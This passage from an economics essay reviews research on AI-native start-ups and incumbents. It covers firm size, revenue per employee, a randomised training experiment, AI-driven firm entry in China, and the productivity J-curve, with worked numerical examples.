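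According to *The Rise of the AI Native Firm*, a summary of the study, the researchers classed 990 companies in the Y Combinator sample as AI-native because they had publicly tagged themselves as AI start-ups. For the larger sample, they trained a statistical model to estimate from a company's description how likely it was to be AI-native. They then linked the companies to workforce records from January 2025.

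"AI-native" in this study therefore mostly means that a company sells AI, which is not the same as being agent-first. A start-up that sold AI to hospitals would count even if people did all of its own work. Some companies may also have tagged themselves to attract investors.

The table compares the AI-native firms with other start-ups of the same industry and cohort.

| Measure | AI-native start-ups |
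|---|---|
| Employees | 25% fewer at Y Combinator, 12% fewer in the larger sample |
| Engineers' share of staff | 13% higher |
| Managers' share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Entry-level workers' share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Levels of seniority | Half a level fewer |
| Valuation | Comparable |

According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, AI start-ups at Y Combinator had about 13 employees on average, and other start-ups there had 42. The AI start-ups were 69% smaller, or 25% smaller after adjusting for industry and cohort. Most of the raw difference seems to come from AI start-ups being newer or being in industries where start-ups are small anyway.

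Kim and Koning also examined whether the companies were smaller because their employees used AI tools or because their products contained AI. AI start-ups named tools such as GitHub Copilot in job advertisements about 2.6 times as often as other start-ups did, but naming them did not predict a smaller staff. Job advertisements are a crude measure of what employees use, however, because a company where everyone uses ChatGPT may never mention it in one. Companies that built AI into their products had roughly ten fewer employees than comparable companies. Gamma, for example, has about 30 employees and serves millions of users, because customers make presentations with its software instead of asking a designer.

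The study measures valuations rather than revenue or profit, so it does not show that AI-native firms perform better. If two start-ups have the same valuation and one has 25% fewer employees, its valuation per employee is automatically a third higher. In the larger sample, AI-native firms' valuation per employee was 76% higher, but investors set those valuations when they were very enthusiastic about AI. Kim and Koning describe their results as correlations. They also compare start-ups with other start-ups, so their results don't show whether either kind is taking business from incumbents.

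Census researchers have come closer to measuring performance. Dinlersoz and colleagues describe a study that searched 60 million American business applications from 2004 to 2023 for signs of AI and found about 22,000. Of these AI-related businesses, those that later hired people had more employees, higher revenue and higher wages than comparable new businesses. The AI-related businesses were also more likely to close, and their output per worker was not measurably different. Nearly all of them started before current AI agents existed, and the study could not distinguish companies that used AI from those that made it.

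### Why revenue per employee misleads

Many start-ups now judge themselves by annual recurring revenue per full-time employee, according to MIT Sloan. In *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, Teo (2026), who runs an AI-based retailer, cites an analysis in which some AI-native firms earned far more per employee than traditional software companies. He adds that this does not prove smaller teams are more productive.

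The measure leaves out what a company pays for AI to do the work. Suppose an agent-first firm and an incumbent each have $100 million in revenue.

| | Agent-first firm | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50 | 300 |
| Direct costs | $80 million, for models | $20 million |
| Gross profit | $20 million | $80 million |
| Revenue per employee | $2 million | $0.33 million |
| Gross profit per employee | $0.4 million | $0.27 million |

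The agent-first firm has six times the revenue per employee but only 1.5 times the gross profit per employee. The assumption that it spends 80% of its revenue on models is not extreme, since Cursor's direct costs were higher than its revenue in early 2026.

Even gross profit per employee can make the smaller firm look better than it is for shareholders, who receive what is left after pay. If direct costs exclude pay and each employee costs $200,000 a year, the agent-first firm has $10 million left and the incumbent has $20 million. The incumbent has more left whenever the average employee costs less than $240,000 a year.

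This result depends heavily on the price of models. If the agent-first firm's model costs fell by half and it kept its prices, it would have $50 million left after pay, two and a half times as much as the incumbent. But its rivals' model costs would probably fall too, and competition could force firms to pass on much of the saving to customers. Revenue per employee would not change when model costs fell, so it is a poor guide to whether an agent-first firm is becoming more profitable.

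### Teaching start-ups to reorganise around AI

The strongest evidence on revenue comes from a randomised experiment, Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026). It followed 515 start-ups from around the world through an online training programme of about three months. Each received weekly technical training and about $25,000 in credits to use AI models. The only planned difference was in a one-hour weekly workshop, where a randomly chosen group studied how AI-native companies had reorganised their work and the others studied standard methods for building a start-up.

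Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes one of the cases, the collection of unpaid invoices. This usually takes eight steps, with a clerk copying information between spreadsheets, accounting software and the bank's website. Giving the clerk an AI assistant to write emails speeds up only one step. The start-up FazeShift had AI run the whole sequence and left people to deal with exceptions.

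| Result | Start-ups that studied the AI cases |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 on average, against 6.1 for the others |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of winning a paying customer | 11 percentage points (18%) higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital they said they needed | 39.5% less |
| Demand for workers | No change |

Because both groups had AI, the experiment measures the effect of learning where to use it, not the effect of having it. The paper concludes that finding where to use AI is a major obstacle for companies. Henderson and Clark's argument about incumbents likewise implies that the difficulty is in rearranging familiar work rather than in getting the technology.

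Most start-ups probably gained much less than the average suggests, because the increase in revenue was largest among the top tenth. Suppose that of 100 start-ups, 90 earn $10,000 each and ten earn $50,000 each, or $1.4 million in total. If the top ten instead earned $176,000 each, total revenue would be 1.9 times as high, even though the other 90 had gained nothing. The programme was also too short to tell whether the new customers would stay. One start-up that went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue had only four paying customers, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

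It is unclear what an incumbent should conclude from this. The start-ups gained from a few hours of examples, which an insurer could show its managers just as easily. But a four-person start-up can change how it works in an afternoon, while an insurer with 20,000 employees would have to change job descriptions, computer systems and controls that regulators have approved. I know of no comparable experiment on how large companies organise their work.

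Incumbents can sometimes gain from AI without reorganising much. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of users and products at a large cross-border online retailer. Adding generative AI to tasks such as answering shoppers' questions and writing product descriptions raised sales by 0% to 16.3%, depending on the task. These percentages are much smaller than in the start-up experiment, but a 1% gain on sales of $10 billion is $100 million.

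### Small firms are entering, but large ones may still grow more

If AI makes a company cheaper to start, more people should start one. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI as “Co-founder”*, using records of every firm that registered in China from 2021 to 2024, more than 12 million in total. They divided the country into hexagons of about five square kilometres and counted a hexagon as rich in AI skills if someone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. They compared these hexagons with others in the same city, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

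After the release, the AI-rich hexagons gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Across China, that adds up to around 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6% of all new registrations. Small firms, with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000), accounted for the whole increase, and fewer large firms entered. The new firms had fewer shareholders, smaller founding teams and a larger share of first-time founders. The largest increases were in businesses that could readily use AI, such as retail and business services.

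China also ended its strict Covid controls within days of ChatGPT's release, and business districts may have recovered faster than other parts of the same city. That probably doesn't explain the effect, which largely vanished when Cai and colleagues used patents unrelated to AI instead. A new company law could explain the shift towards small firms. Since July 2024, it has required shareholders to pay in their registered capital within five years, which gave founders a reason to register less. The comparison within cities removes the law's effect only if founders responded similarly in both kinds of hexagon.

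More entrants do not necessarily mean more strong competitors. In *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, Kim and Kang studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products. After ChatGPT's release, many more people launched products alone, but teams still dominated the top of the rankings.

American start-ups also seem to be getting smaller and more numerous. Gupta et al. found that existing start-ups in the fields most exposed to generative AI became more productive and raised new funding sooner. New start-ups created roughly as many jobs as existing ones lost. Venture capital firms that specialise in these fields made about 8% more investments, but their first investments in companies were about 12% smaller, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*.

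In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used employees' résumés to estimate how much listed American companies invested in AI during the 2010s. Companies that hired more AI specialists grew faster, mainly by introducing new products. To check that companies were not hiring these specialists simply because they were growing, the researchers used companies' existing ties to universities that trained many of them. The growth came mostly from larger firms, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated, which fits the fall in displacement after 2000.

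The results may differ because companies now need fewer AI specialists and, as Gil argued, less data of their own. But the two studies also measure different things, so both could be right about the present. Suppose 1,000 new firms enter a market and sell $100,000 each, while a company with $10 billion in sales grows by 2%. The entrants have added $100 million in sales and the incumbent $200 million. Judged by the number of new firms, AI would seem to favour entrants, even though the incumbent added more sales.

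### Why incumbents may adopt early and gain late

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, explains a similar delay in American factories' adoption of electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long metal shafts near the ceiling. Belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners put machines where the shafts could reach them and often built factories with several storeys, because power was easier to transmit over short distances.

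At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the factory much the same. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build cheaper single-storey factories and switch off one machine without stopping the rest. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s.

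Waiting could be sensible for the owners, because their steam-powered factories had cost a lot to build and still made money. New and fast-growing industries were building factories anyway and could design them around electric motors. However, David's history is about old factories rather than old companies, and an established manufacturer could also build a new factory. Similarly, an insurer today could set up a separate agent-first business instead of rebuilding its claims department. Office procedures should also be quicker to replace than buildings.

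Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave a more general explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company that adopts a major new technology has to redesign work, train people and organise its data. These investments are valuable, but accounts and official statistics mostly treat them as ordinary costs. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while the company is making them and too high when they start to pay off. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

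For example, a company with 100 employees produces $20 million of services a year. It then assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around agents instead of doing their normal jobs, and output falls to $18 million. Measured productivity is down 10%, although the redesign may well be worth more than the lost $2 million. The next year the company produces $23 million with the same 100 people. Measured productivity is 15% above its starting point, but some of that gain is a return on the previous year's investment.

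McElheran et al. (2025) found this pattern in American factories, using Census data for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI, for uses such as machine vision and predicting equipment failures, became less productive and less profitable at first. The losses fell mainly on older businesses, partly because older factories dropped management practices such as setting and monitoring production targets when they adopted AI. Among companies that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, but this overstates the growth a company could expect when it started using AI because it leaves out the companies that failed. The data also predate generative AI, which needs less equipment than a robot on a production line.

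If incumbents in services go through a similar dip, entrants will have more time to win customers. But very profitable incumbents, such as JPMorgan, can afford a longer dip than most start-ups.

Most companies do not seem to have reached the dip in productivity that the J-curve predicts before the rise. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. They expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three. Finance chiefs in a separate American survey were more positive, crediting AI with an average productivity gain of 1.8% in 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*.

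A simpler explanation than the J-curve is that companies have done little with AI. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In the Census Bureau's survey of late 2023 and early 2024, half the businesses using AI had made no organisational changes for it. The median company in the finance chiefs' survey had revenue of $46 million, and the median planned spending on AI for 2026 was $35,000, which would pay for very little reorganisation.
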